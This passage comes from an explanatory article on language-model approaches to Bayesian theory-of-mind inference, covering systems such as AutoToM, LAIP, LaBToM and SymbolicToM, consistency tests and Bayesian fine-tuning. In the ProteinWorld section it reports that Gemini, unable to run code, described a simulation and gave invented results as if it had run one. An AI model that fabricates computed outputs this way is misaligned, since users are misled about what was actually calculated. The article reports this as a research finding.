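| GPT-3.5 | 0.620 | −0.019 | −0.151 | 0.113 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.546 | 0.299 | −0.110 | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.140 |

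Comparing the "program" and "model" results shows the effect of having the model do the arithmetic. The likelihoods from GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 gave a correlation above 0.6 when a program did the arithmetic, but the correlation disappeared when the models did the multiplying and rescaling. Mixtral was further from the exact posterior when it did its own arithmetic than when it answered directly. GPT-4o did slightly better without the program, but this is probably chance, since each combination had only five runs per walk.

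The remaining differences in the "program" columns are mostly errors in the likelihoods, and they are large for the weaker models. Some may reflect reasonable disagreement about how often restaurants close or people wander. GPT-4o mini's average divergence of 0.022 is about the same as that of Mia's distorted scores, despite a high correlation of 0.960.

Running LAIP's steps in separate calls also helped. When a single prompt contained all the steps, GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.796 and GPT-4o mini's to 0.611. No other model that completed the single-prompt version got above 0.171.

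Gelpí and colleagues also tried LAIP with GPT-4 on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, which have no exact posterior available and are scored by accuracy.

| What the goal question depends on | People | GPT-4 alone | BIP-ALM with GPT-J, text only | LAIP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true belief | 85.8% | 48.0% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| A false belief | 76.7% | 42.7% | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| A belief updated during the search, as in Karen's case | 65.0% | 2.7% | 30.7% | 80.4% |
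| Future actions | 68.3% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 64.3% |
| All | 74.0% | 34.0% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

LAIP's gain on questions like Karen's is very large. Its action probabilities must add up to one under each hypothesis, so leaving the chips behind is evidence against wanting them. On questions about false beliefs, LAIP did no better than guessing between the two options. GPT-4 may have judged actions partly by what the containers really held, which would explain this result, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm that.

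### Running GPT-4o forwards and backwards

A model can predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires, and it can also infer beliefs and desires from actions. If both abilities come from the same understanding of people, applying Bayes' rule to the model's predictions should reproduce its inferences. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, John Muchovej, Amanda Royka and colleagues tested whether it does.

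In their first setting, ContainerWorld, a closed box is beside a character called Jason and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about each container and likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and true contents, asked which container he would open, and read the token probabilities.

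GPT-4o agreed with a rule-based model of sensible behaviour in 87.24% of cases. A program that always answered "box" would do almost as well, because the nearby box is the sensible choice 85% of the time. GPT-4o, however, chose the box in only 74.07% of cases. If it always named one of the two containers, these percentages imply that it was right on 34 of the 36 cases where Jason should cross the room, and wrong on 29 of the 207 where he should not.

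MovieWorld keeps the same structure but is about films. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is action, romance or both. Agreement with the same rules fell to 60.08%, well below what a program would get by always choosing the earlier film. By the same arithmetic, in all 97 errors GPT-4o sent the character to the later film when the earlier one would do. A judge that makes this error gives too little weight to the inconvenience of waiting, so it would treat a long wait as weaker evidence of a strong preference than it should.

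The two worlds differ slightly, though. Jason can take just an apple from a mixed box, but nobody can watch only the action half of an action romance. Someone who dislikes romance could therefore reasonably wait for a pure action film. That situation covers only 18 of the 243 cases, so it can't explain most of the errors.

The correlation between GPT-4o's action probabilities in the two worlds was only 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions instead, the correlations were 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 for both inferred together.

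The third study is the closest to what AutoToM does. The researchers used Bayes' rule to invert GPT-4o's action predictions and compared the result with its direct inferences. The correlations were around zero or negative in ContainerWorld and positive in MovieWorld, but even the positive ones were weaker than the near-perfect match that a single consistent model should produce.

Jason opens the box under most combinations of belief and desire, so seeing him open it hardly changes the exact posterior. This comparison therefore depends heavily on the prior, and it may penalize GPT-4o for assuming a different one when it answered directly.

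A more lenient check does not use the prior. It gives the inferred belief or desire back to GPT-4o and tests whether the model then predicts the original action.

| What GPT-4o inferred | Predicts the original action, ContainerWorld | Predicts the original action, MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 77.55% | 81.13% |
| Desire | 57.6% | 83.45% |
| Both together | 55.56% | 88.89% |

The two lowest figures are not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two actions. The last row uses only 18 prompts per world, so the difference there is six answers. GPT-4o was also more consistent in MovieWorld, even though its predictions agreed with the rules less often there, so a model can be fairly consistent and still wrong.

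Muchovej and colleagues used only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other models to behave similarly, but newer reasoning models may well not. In Bob's case, asking GPT-4o how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis and then applying Bayes' rule came much closer to the exact posterior than asking it directly how likely each hypothesis was given the evidence, so the result doesn't count against using GPT-4o for inverse planning.

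### Scores that contradict one another

Probabilities can be faulty even when nobody knows the right ones. Mia's raw scores are an example. With equal priors on her three possible beliefs, the scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90 imply a probability of 0.75 that she opens the drawer first. The scores for the basket also imply 0.75. She can open only one of them first, so someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each at these prices would pay $1.50 and get back $1, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book.

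Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts of real events by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They tested whether the forecasts followed three rules, using ten sets of questions for each: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, and a stricter condition should never be more probable than a looser one.

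When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule failed in more than half of the cases. Gemini gave 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date and 88% to no blockade or quarantine by then. It gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbas and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, failures fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 cases for Gemma.

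The failure rate in separate chats overstates how bad the probabilities are. The test counts any inconsistency as a failure, however small, so giving 50% to an event and 55% to its negation fails just as 35% and 88% would. The models also answered with random sampling switched on, so even the same question asked twice could have produced a "contradiction". At least one pair of supposedly equivalent questions was not quite equivalent, because one asked whether courts would "block" a set of postal voting rules and the other whether they would "strike down" those rules. A court can block rules without striking them down.

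AutoToM could put related judgements in one chat to make them agree, but an early mistake could then influence all the later ones.

Earlier work found contradictions in simpler settings. Filbry and colleagues cite *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Zhu and Griffiths found incoherent judgements about pairs of events. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites work in which larger models broke probability rules less often than smaller ones.

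*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses the law of iterated expectation, which requires a probability to equal the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by how probable each condition is. A program could apply this to Mia by asking the judge directly for the probability that she opens the drawer first, then comparing the answer with the 0.75 that the judge's scores imply. Passing this test would prove little, because a judge that gave every action a probability of one half under every hypothesis would always pass, yet its scores would never change the probabilities of the hypotheses, whatever Mia did.

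### Twenty Questions

Filbry and colleagues then tested how models update on a series of observations. Their first task was Twenty Questions, with 40 hidden animals. This task is unusually close to AutoToM because it uses a language model to propose hypotheses and yes-or-no judgements to score them.

The model's own posterior came from asking the model, for each animal, whether it fitted all the answers so far. The program rescaled these compatibility scores to add up to one. For the comparison posterior, the model gave the probability of each single answer for each animal, and the program multiplied each animal's probabilities together. If the model were consistent, the two posteriors would agree.

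Suppose the game has reached five answers, and the model gives an otter 0.9 on each of them and a beaver 0.9 on four and 0.3 on the fifth. The products are 0.59 and 0.20, so the otter is three times as probable. If the model then scores the whole history at once and gives the otter 0.95 and the beaver 0.05, the ratio is 19, which treats a mild mismatch as nearly conclusive.

None of the five models tested without reasoning stayed close to the Bayesian version, which multiplies the single-answer scores, for more than a few questions. They also played worse when they acted on their own posteriors. The probability they gave to the true animal ended up at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian version's. The Bayesian version had some advantage, because the answers came from a language model with almost the same prompt as the one that produced the single-answer scores.

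With reasoning switched on, all three models that supported it improved substantially. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. According to Filbry and colleagues, it compares a model's stated posterior with the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods, for four fixed hypotheses.

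### Invented proteins

Twenty Questions can show only whether the model combines the likelihoods consistently, not whether they are right. Filbry and colleagues therefore built ProteinWorld, a task with a known answer in which a model has to identify a protein from laboratory measurements. They invented the proteins, so the model can't recall them from training. The prompt gives the prior and every formula needed to calculate the likelihoods.

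In one small example, an experiment measures a property of an unidentified protein, which is one of four candidates, and the result is −1.47. The property has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for a protein called Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. The formula for the normal distribution gives likelihoods of 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.012 for Nebulase, a ratio of about 29. The result practically rules out the other two proteins. With equal priors, the exact posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

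Gemma 4 31B without reasoning answered 0.643 and 0.357. It picked the right protein and correctly excluded two others, but the ratio between its two probabilities was 1.8 instead of 29. With reasoning, it answered 0.967 and 0.033.

In the full test, with eight proteins and up to six experiments, the reasoning models had a KL divergence close to zero regardless of the number of experiments. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers that were cut off. They also used thousands of extra tokens rechecking correct results, which would take a lot of compute if a program needed a posterior after every action.

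The hard version of ProteinWorld has no neat formula for the likelihood. Each measurement depends on several hidden properties a, so the likelihood is an average over all the values that those properties could take:

P(y | protein) = ∫ P(y | a) · P(a | protein) da

A computer can approximate this by drawing many random values of *a* and averaging the results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one example. The reference column comes from the researchers' own simulation.

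| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence from the reference | – | 1.07 | 4.89 | Below 0.01 |

When Gemini could not run code, it identified the need for a simulation, described one, and reported invented results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it replaced the hidden properties with their averages and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. These zeros produce the very high KL divergence, which the researchers calculate by counting each zero as one in a million.

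When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within 0.014 of every reference value. Not every model invented simulation output. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it could not run code and went straight to a rough approximation.

### Training a model to update correctly

Another option is to train a model on the answers that Bayes' rule would give. *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a flight-recommendation task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the resulting models.

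In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller gives each feature a hidden weight from −1 to 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. The exact Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for every set of weights and updates it after each choice.

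One copy of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and another on the traveller's true choices. After training, the first copy agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model's agreement rate was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses works better than training on the traveller's actual choices, because the evidence always supports the guesses. In the early rounds the evidence isn't enough to predict what the traveller will choose, so the actual choice is partly noise.

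Both trained models' recommendations stayed about as good when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the earlier rounds, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Bayesian-trained model made a mistake, it gave an average probability of 52% to the exact assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Both models were still overconfident, putting more probability on their top-ranked flight than the exact assistant did.

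The researchers also estimated each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity, then fed those beliefs into the exact assistant. The Bayesian-trained model was about as accurate as its beliefs allowed, so its remaining errors came mainly from inaccuracies in those beliefs. The model trained on true choices had information about the traveller that it did not use.

Training of this kind needs thousands of cases with a known posterior. Researchers can easily generate these for flights because they decide how travellers choose. For everyday stories, someone would first have to decide how often a person like Mia opens the wrong container.

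### Agreement with people

Scores can also be compared with human judgements, which are available for ordinary stories. According to AutoToM's code page, Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two classic studies, one about food trucks and one about inferring a person's goal while they are still moving. The page describes AutoToM's confidence estimates as "human-like".

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes the food-truck task, which inspired Bob's restaurants. A hungry student can see a Korean truck but not the parking spot behind a wall. The student walks round the wall, finds a Lebanese truck, and returns to the Korean one. The natural conclusion is that the student was hoping for a Mexican truck, which is in neither spot. A system can reach this conclusion only if "Mexican" is on its list of hypotheses, so the task tests which hypotheses a system considers as well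 as the likelihoods it assigns.

Agreement with people is only indirect evidence that a system's likelihoods are accurate, because the system could be making the same mistakes people make. People's judgements are close to the exact calculation in simple worlds, but people also keep early guesses for too long, as they did with the numbers around 30.

A chain of correlations is even weaker evidence. Gelpí and colleagues had no human data for their restaurant task. LAIP correlates at 0.94 with the exact model, and similar exact models correlate strongly with people, so they suggest that LAIP's answers match human intuitions. But even if the second correlation were 0.90, the correlation between LAIP and people could be as low as 0.70.

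### Stories that supply no likelihoods

ProteinWorld gives the model every formula, so success there shows only that the model can set up the problem and do the arithmetic. A story about Mia doesn't include the probability that she checks the basket first when she thinks the keys are in the drawer, so the model has to estimate it. A reasoning model that put the likelihood ratio at 2.4 instead of 9 would reach the wrong posterior even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly, and a test based on the model's own numbers wouldn't detect the error.

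Better arithmetic by the model changes little within AutoToM, because ordinary code already does the arithmetic. It matters more to the choice between AutoToM and simply asking a strong model. In Bob's case, GPT-4o's arithmetic was good enough to make the program unnecessary. Filbry and colleagues compared these two approaches in Twenty Questions. An existing system, BED-LLM, prompts the model only for the probability of one answer about one animal and does the rest in code. Newer reasoning models identified the animals about as well when given a single prompt to do everything themselves.

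That result may not hold for stories about people. In Liao and colleagues' tests, adding a Bayesian structure still raised GPT-5.4's score on MMToM-QA by 22 points. GPT-5.4 may be able to weigh evidence but fail to pick it out of a long search of an apartment, where it isn't stated outright as it is in a guessing game.

LAIP's last experiment shows what can go wrong when even the list of actions is open-ended. Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. Alice is a language model with set preferences, including Thai and Indian food, so her true preferences are known. On three occasions, illness or a lack of options keeps her from eating what she likes, and on the other she chooses Thai food.

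LAIP gave Thai and Indian food a combined 37.1%. GPT-4o, asked directly, gave them 4.7% and put 62.2% on comfort food, cheap food and simple home cooking, which fit what Alice ate but don't account for why she ate it. LAIP's answer is clearly better, but it gave Indian food almost the same probability as Thai food (18.5% and 18.9%), although Alice had chosen only Thai. It also gave 14.5% to Mexican food, which was not among her true preferences.

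The published formula offers one explanation. LAIP writes six possible actions in advance, and Alice's real action may not match any of them word for word. LAIP therefore weights each of the six by its similarity to the real action, using a softmax, which exponentiates the similarities and rescales them to sum to 1. Similarities between short texts tend to be close together. If the matching action scored 0.9 and the other five scored 0.5 each, the match would get a weight of only 0.23, and the five actions Alice did not take would share the remaining 0.77.

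Suppose Alice's choice has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other five actions. The likelihood ratio should be 9, but after this weighting it is about 1.4, even though the language model's likelihoods and the program's arithmetic are both correct.

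## Leaving the calculation to a program

LAIP, the system that inferred Bob's tastes in food, applies Bayes' rule with ordinary code but still gets its likelihoods from a language model. A program can compute the likelihoods too, so that the language model only translates English into logical formulas or code. A planning program then calculates how probable each action would be under each belief and goal.

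*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called LaBToM. It rates sentences about what the player of a maze game believes. The player wants one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each door opens only with a key of the same colour, and some keys are in closed boxes. An onlooker sees every move but doesn't know which gem the player wants or where the player expects to find the keys.

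### One sentence through LaBToM

Take a maze with three boxes, one of which holds a blue key, and the sentence "The player thought that the blue key must be in box 3." LaBToM turns it into a rating in five steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, translates the sentence into a formula, roughly believes(player, must(blue key in box 3)). Its prompt contains 36 example translations. It draws ten candidates by sequential Monte Carlo, under a grammar that excludes invalid formulas, and LaBToM keeps the one with the highest weight.
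2. A program replaces "must" with a threshold. The sentence now means that the player gives at least 0.95 probability to the key being in box 3. "Might" has a threshold of 0.20, "likely" 0.70 and plain "believes" 0.75.
3. The program lists the beliefs the player could have started with. It splits the probability into three equal units and tries every way of spreading them over the possible places. Three places allow ten beliefs, and the sentence is true of only one of them, which puts all three units on box 3.
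4. The program simulates the game for every combination of gem, true state and starting belief, here 4 × 3 × 10 = 120. When the player finds a box empty, the units on that box disappear. Each move gets a probability from the policy in Mia's detour, which makes costly moves less probable, and the program multiplies these probabilities together.
5. The program compares how well the moves fit the sentence and its negation:

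rating = P(moves | true) / [P(moves | true) + P(moves | false)]

Suppose the player walks past boxes 1 and 2 to box 3, and these moves have a probability of 0.9 when the sentence is true and 0.3 on average when it is false. LaBToM's rating measures the evidence for the sentence starting from even odds, so it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. With equal priors on the ten beliefs, the sentence would start with a prior of one in ten, and its posterior would be only 0.25.

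People seem to rate sentences in a similar way. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the system in mazes where the player knew where all the keys were. When the system started each sentence at even odds, its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, compared with 0.86 when it gave the possible states equal priors.

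Because LaBToM uses three units, the player can give a statement a probability of only 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. "Likely", "believes" and "must" all have thresholds above 2/3, so in practice they all require certainty. Comparisons such as "more likely to be in box 1 than box 2" still work, because they need no threshold.

### Agreement with human ratings

Ying and colleagues asked 42 people to watch animations of the game and write sentences about the player's beliefs. This produced 469 usable sentences. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, then rated some of these sentences at several points in each of 20 mazes. One group rated sentences about what the player believed at that point, and the other rated sentences about what the player had believed at the start. The table gives the correlations with the average human rating.

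| System | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, player cannot plan | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, player knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The two weakened versions of LaBToM use the same exact arithmetic as the full one. One assumes a player who cannot plan and just moves closer to the gem, so a detour to a box is little evidence of where that player expected a key. The other, which is the 2024 system, assumes the player knows where the keys are. Its correlation was 0.92 in mazes where that assumption was true, but fell to 0.10 in mazes where the player could be wrong.

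The language models' best prompts included a picture or video, a description of the moves in relation to the boxes and doors, and human ratings of the other four sentences about the same maze. Even with this help, GPT-4o gave 0.8 or more to many sentences that people thought improbable. LaBToM had the advantage of an exact symbolic map, but when GPT-4o received that map in place of the picture, its correlations fell to 0.32 for current beliefs and 0.20 for initial ones.

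LaBToM's thresholds were also tuned on the human ratings used to test it. This seems to matter little, because even the worst-fitting thresholds gave 0.71. A bigger concern is that the models it was compared with, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. Newer reasoning models came close to exact posteriors in ProteinWorld, where the prompt supplied all the rules, and might do much better in these mazes too.

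LaBToM had a forerunner that inferred only goals. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 translate descriptions of an obstacle course into code, and a planner then calculated which trophy a contestant was trying to reach. In one description, a silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and a bronze one is five steps south, and she walks four steps south. People and NIPE favoured bronze, but GPT-4 favoured silver, although Alice had walked past it. Over 18 descriptions, NIPE's correlation with human judgements was 0.93 and GPT-4's was 0.66. GPT-4's correlation was close to zero when a key could open only doors of a different colour.

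### Belief graphs

A program can also track beliefs without probabilities. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues did this with SymbolicToM in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), and Jung and colleagues later used the program to draft their annotations. SymbolicToM keeps one graph of the true state, one for each person's beliefs, and one for each person's view of what another believes. A link in a graph might record that some celery is in a basket.

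Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a box. A language model writes the state that results from Bob's move, "The celery is in the box." Other software turns this into a link and finds older links that contradict it. The program then treats everyone connected to the event in the graph of the true state as a witness, and updates a graph only if everyone whose beliefs it involves is a witness. The graph of Bob's beliefs changes, but the graph of Alice's beliefs and the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes stay the same.

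To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, the program retrieves the sentences behind his view of her beliefs. It then asks a language model only where the celery is. This resembles deleting the events a character did not see, which worked well on false-belief stories in Jung and colleagues' tests.

Zhang and colleagues report that SymbolicToM answers 98.6% of ToMi questions correctly with GPT-4o, compared to 88.3% for AutoToM. They could not apply SymbolicToM to any of their other four benchmarks.

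SymbolicToM's rules fit ToMi almost perfectly. ToMi's stories use only six kinds of sentence, and a character knows about a move exactly when she was in the room. Within those limits, SymbolicToM works well on new plots. Sclar and colleagues wrote three sets of longer stories with more moves, rooms or active characters. GPT-4 scored 58%, 62% and 97% on them alone, and 100% on each with SymbolicToM. A version of GPT-3 trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original test but only 51%, 68% and 32% on the new stories.

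Other kinds of sentence cause more trouble. In Kavya's story, the monkey comes into the shop where she works. If the graph places them both in the shop, the program counts her as a witness and concludes that she knows about the damaged roses. The story says she was unaware of the monkey, but the graph has no link for that. Sclar and colleagues give the example of Anne, who is in the USA but doesn't witness everything that happens there. Rewording ToMi's sentences also lowered the scores considerably, because the software missed contradictions or extracted the wrong links. SymbolicToM still did much better than the unaided models on questions about beliefs.

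The graphs contain no goals, so an action cannot serve as evidence of what someone wants or believes. They also leave out ordinary facts about places. In one ToMi template, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. ToMi's answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. In a test with 20 people, 80% agreed when the object was a hat and the new container was a box, but only 20% agreed when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry, presumably because a pantry is usually in or near the kitchen, where Ethan had gone.

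*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) replaces the graph software with two prompts that have a language model write the record of beliefs and then answer from it. This should work better on freely worded text, but no code enforces the rules for updating the record.

### Checking predictions against known results

Some hypotheses make predictions that a program can check. In the Zendo experiments of *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, GPT-3.5 wrote the code that checked each rule against the scenes. Write x for a scene, h(x) = 1 if the rule accepts it, and y = 1 if the scene really follows the hidden rule. The likelihood is

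P(y = 1 | x, h) = δ if h(x) = 1, and 1 − ε if h(x) = 0

With δ and ε both equal to 1, the rule has no exceptions. Lower values allow for scenes that the rule gets wrong. The 2026 extension by Piriyakulkij and colleagues centres δ on 0.7 and ε on 0.9. For number categories and list puzzles, it uses a single probability θ that an example has the wrong label:

P(all examples | h) ∝ Π [(1 − θ) if y = h(x), or θ if y ≠ h(x)]

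The product runs over the examples. Piriyakulkij and colleagues start with θ = 0.01 and then fit it to human answers. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* uses the same form for its classification tasks, with a fixed smoothing constant of 0.05. A wrong prediction affects the score very differently under these settings.

| Setting | Likelihood of a right prediction relative to a wrong one |
|---|---|
| No exceptions | Unlimited, since one wrong prediction eliminates the rule |
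| θ = 0.01 | 99 |
| Smoothing constant of 0.05 | 19 |
| ε = 0.9, when the rule rejects the scene | 9 |
| δ = 0.7, when the rule accepts the scene | 2.3 |

Researchers choose these numbers, much as they choose a number for "unlikely". But they can fit these numbers to known results, and whether a prediction came true doesn't depend on how a model rates it.

Zhang, Lian and Li tested their sequential Monte Carlo method on seven small tasks, each with 100 training examples, using Llama 3 70B. It did better on all seven than a single run of an older method that keeps only one hypothesis. Average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 98.3% at separating two clusters of points, and from 78.3% to 100% at discovering that a label depends on whether a list contains a zero. The mean squared error in fitting a quadratic curve fell from 74.8 to 3.1.

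The improvement took about 16 times as long as a single run. The weights also leave out the prior probability of each hypothesis. The language model applies each hypothesis to the data, so a wrong prediction can mean either that the hypothesis is bad or that the model made an arithmetic mistake. The code used for Zendo avoids this problem, provided GPT-3.5 translated the rule correctly.

All of this needs repeated cases with known results, and a story about one person rarely has them. "Mia believes the keys are in the drawer" predicts nothing until someone adds that she wants the keys and looks where she expects to find them. Then a program could check the hypothesis against which drawers and baskets she opened on twenty mornings, if her belief stayed the same. But Kavya arranges only one bouquet, and every hypothesis that predicts she will do so gets the same score of 0.95, so the check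 cannot distinguish between them.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran into a similar limit with a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to work out which product they want. They found that a Python program generally cannot express whether an answer fits a particular shampoo, so the assistant asks a language model for the likelihood, as AutoToM does.

### Programs that the model writes

LaBToM and NIPE both depend on a world that researchers largely wrote by hand. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) tries to remove that dependence. For each new situation, the system gathers relevant background knowledge and builds a small probabilistic program, code that specifies how each uncertain quantity depends on the others. General-purpose software can then compute the posterior.

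For Kavya's story, the program would need the variables and rules that a modeller would otherwise write by hand, along with their probabilities. If the language model supplies those probabilities, it is still estimating likelihoods. But the estimates are more consistent than those from separate prompts, because the probabilities of Kavya's possible actions must sum to one and the program uses the same number wherever it is needed.

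Comparing the 2025 system with human reasoning, as its researchers do, checks its programs only indirectly. A program can leave out something important in a story and still give an answer close to the human average. Small puzzles allow a stricter test because, unlike stories, they come with example inputs and outputs that expose faulty code. With five proposals per new example, Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system predicted human accuracy on 250 list puzzles better than an earlier search through up to 500,000 programs.

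In LaBToM, Ying and colleagues translated 125 individual sentences by hand and checked how often the automatic translations had the same meaning.

| Translator | Formulas with words such as "believes" and "might" | Formulas written as bare probability comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with the grammar | 91% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without it | 69% | 36% |
| Gemini Flash 8B without it | 80% | 68% |

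The two kinds of formula can express the same things, but translating into the one closer to English is far easier. Replacing the automatic translations with handmade ones raised LaBToM's correlation with people's judgments from 0.76 to 0.81.

At 91% accuracy per sentence, a ten-sentence story would be translated without a mistake only 39% of the time if errors were independent. LaBToM mostly avoids this problem because its maze needs no translation. NIPE does translate the world into code. It rejects code that is invalid or won't run, but code that runs can still describe the wrong world.

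Some of the errors are serious. In one of LaBToM's examples, "The player believes that box 3 is empty" became a bare comparison with an extra condition that box 3 really is empty, which makes a false belief impossible. The handmade translations contain errors too, and one of those printed from LaBToM's prompt turns a blue key into a red one.

### Exact answers about the wrong world

Consider this short story:

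Mia left her keys in the drawer and went out. At five, Tom moved them to the basket. Mia came home at six and opened the drawer.

A translator that assumes events happened in the order they are told puts Mia back in the hall before Tom moves the keys. SymbolicToM explicitly requires stories to be in chronological order. Suppose the program gives anyone present a 0.98 chance of knowing about the move, and anyone absent a 0.02 chance. As before, Mia opens the drawer first with probability 0.9 if she thinks the keys are there, and 0.1 if she thinks they are in the basket.

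| Translation | Drawer belief before she acts | Drawer belief after she opens the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Mia was out when Tom moved the keys | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Mia was in the hall | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Both kept, with 0.7 on Mia being in the hall | 0.31 | 0.80 |

With the wrong translation, the program assigns a 98% probability to Mia expecting the keys in the basket. The probability is still 84% after she opens the drawer, which the program can treat only as a slip. The arithmetic is correct. A strong language model that reads the original text would probably avoid the mistake, because it can use the two times and the word "had", and newer models get nearly all plain false-belief stories right. AutoToM uses a language model to judge likelihoods, but it also works from an extracted timeline, so it could put Mia in the wrong place too.

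Keeping both translations would help, because the opened drawer would then be evidence about which translation is right as well as about Mia. The probability that she was in the hall would fall from 0.70 to 0.23. LaBToM's sampler already produces several weighted translations of each sentence, but LaBToM uses only the best one. Ying and colleagues leave using the others for future work.

A planner's shortcuts can cause similar trouble. To save time, LaBToM estimates the effort a move will require by averaging over the states the player considers possible, as if the player would learn the true state right after the move. If Mia gives the drawer a 60% chance and the basket 40%, and checking them takes 10 seconds and 2 seconds, opening the basket first takes 8 seconds on average. Standing still for a second before doing so takes 9. But the shortcut puts the time for standing still at 1 + 0.6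 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.8 seconds, so a program that used it would predict that Mia hesitates. LaBToM's strong agreement with people in the mazes suggests that such errors were not a major problem there.

The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the size of the world. LaBToM's largest mazes had nine possible states. Spreading three units of probability over those states allows 165 starting beliefs, which makes 5,940 combinations of gem, state and belief. Calculating over these combinations took up to 20 seconds per move. Spreading three units over the 59,049 arrangements of the test apartment would allow about 34 trillion beliefs. Ying and colleagues expect larger worlds to need random sampling. The program would then no longer check every possibility and could miss the true belief, as AutoToM can with its short lists.
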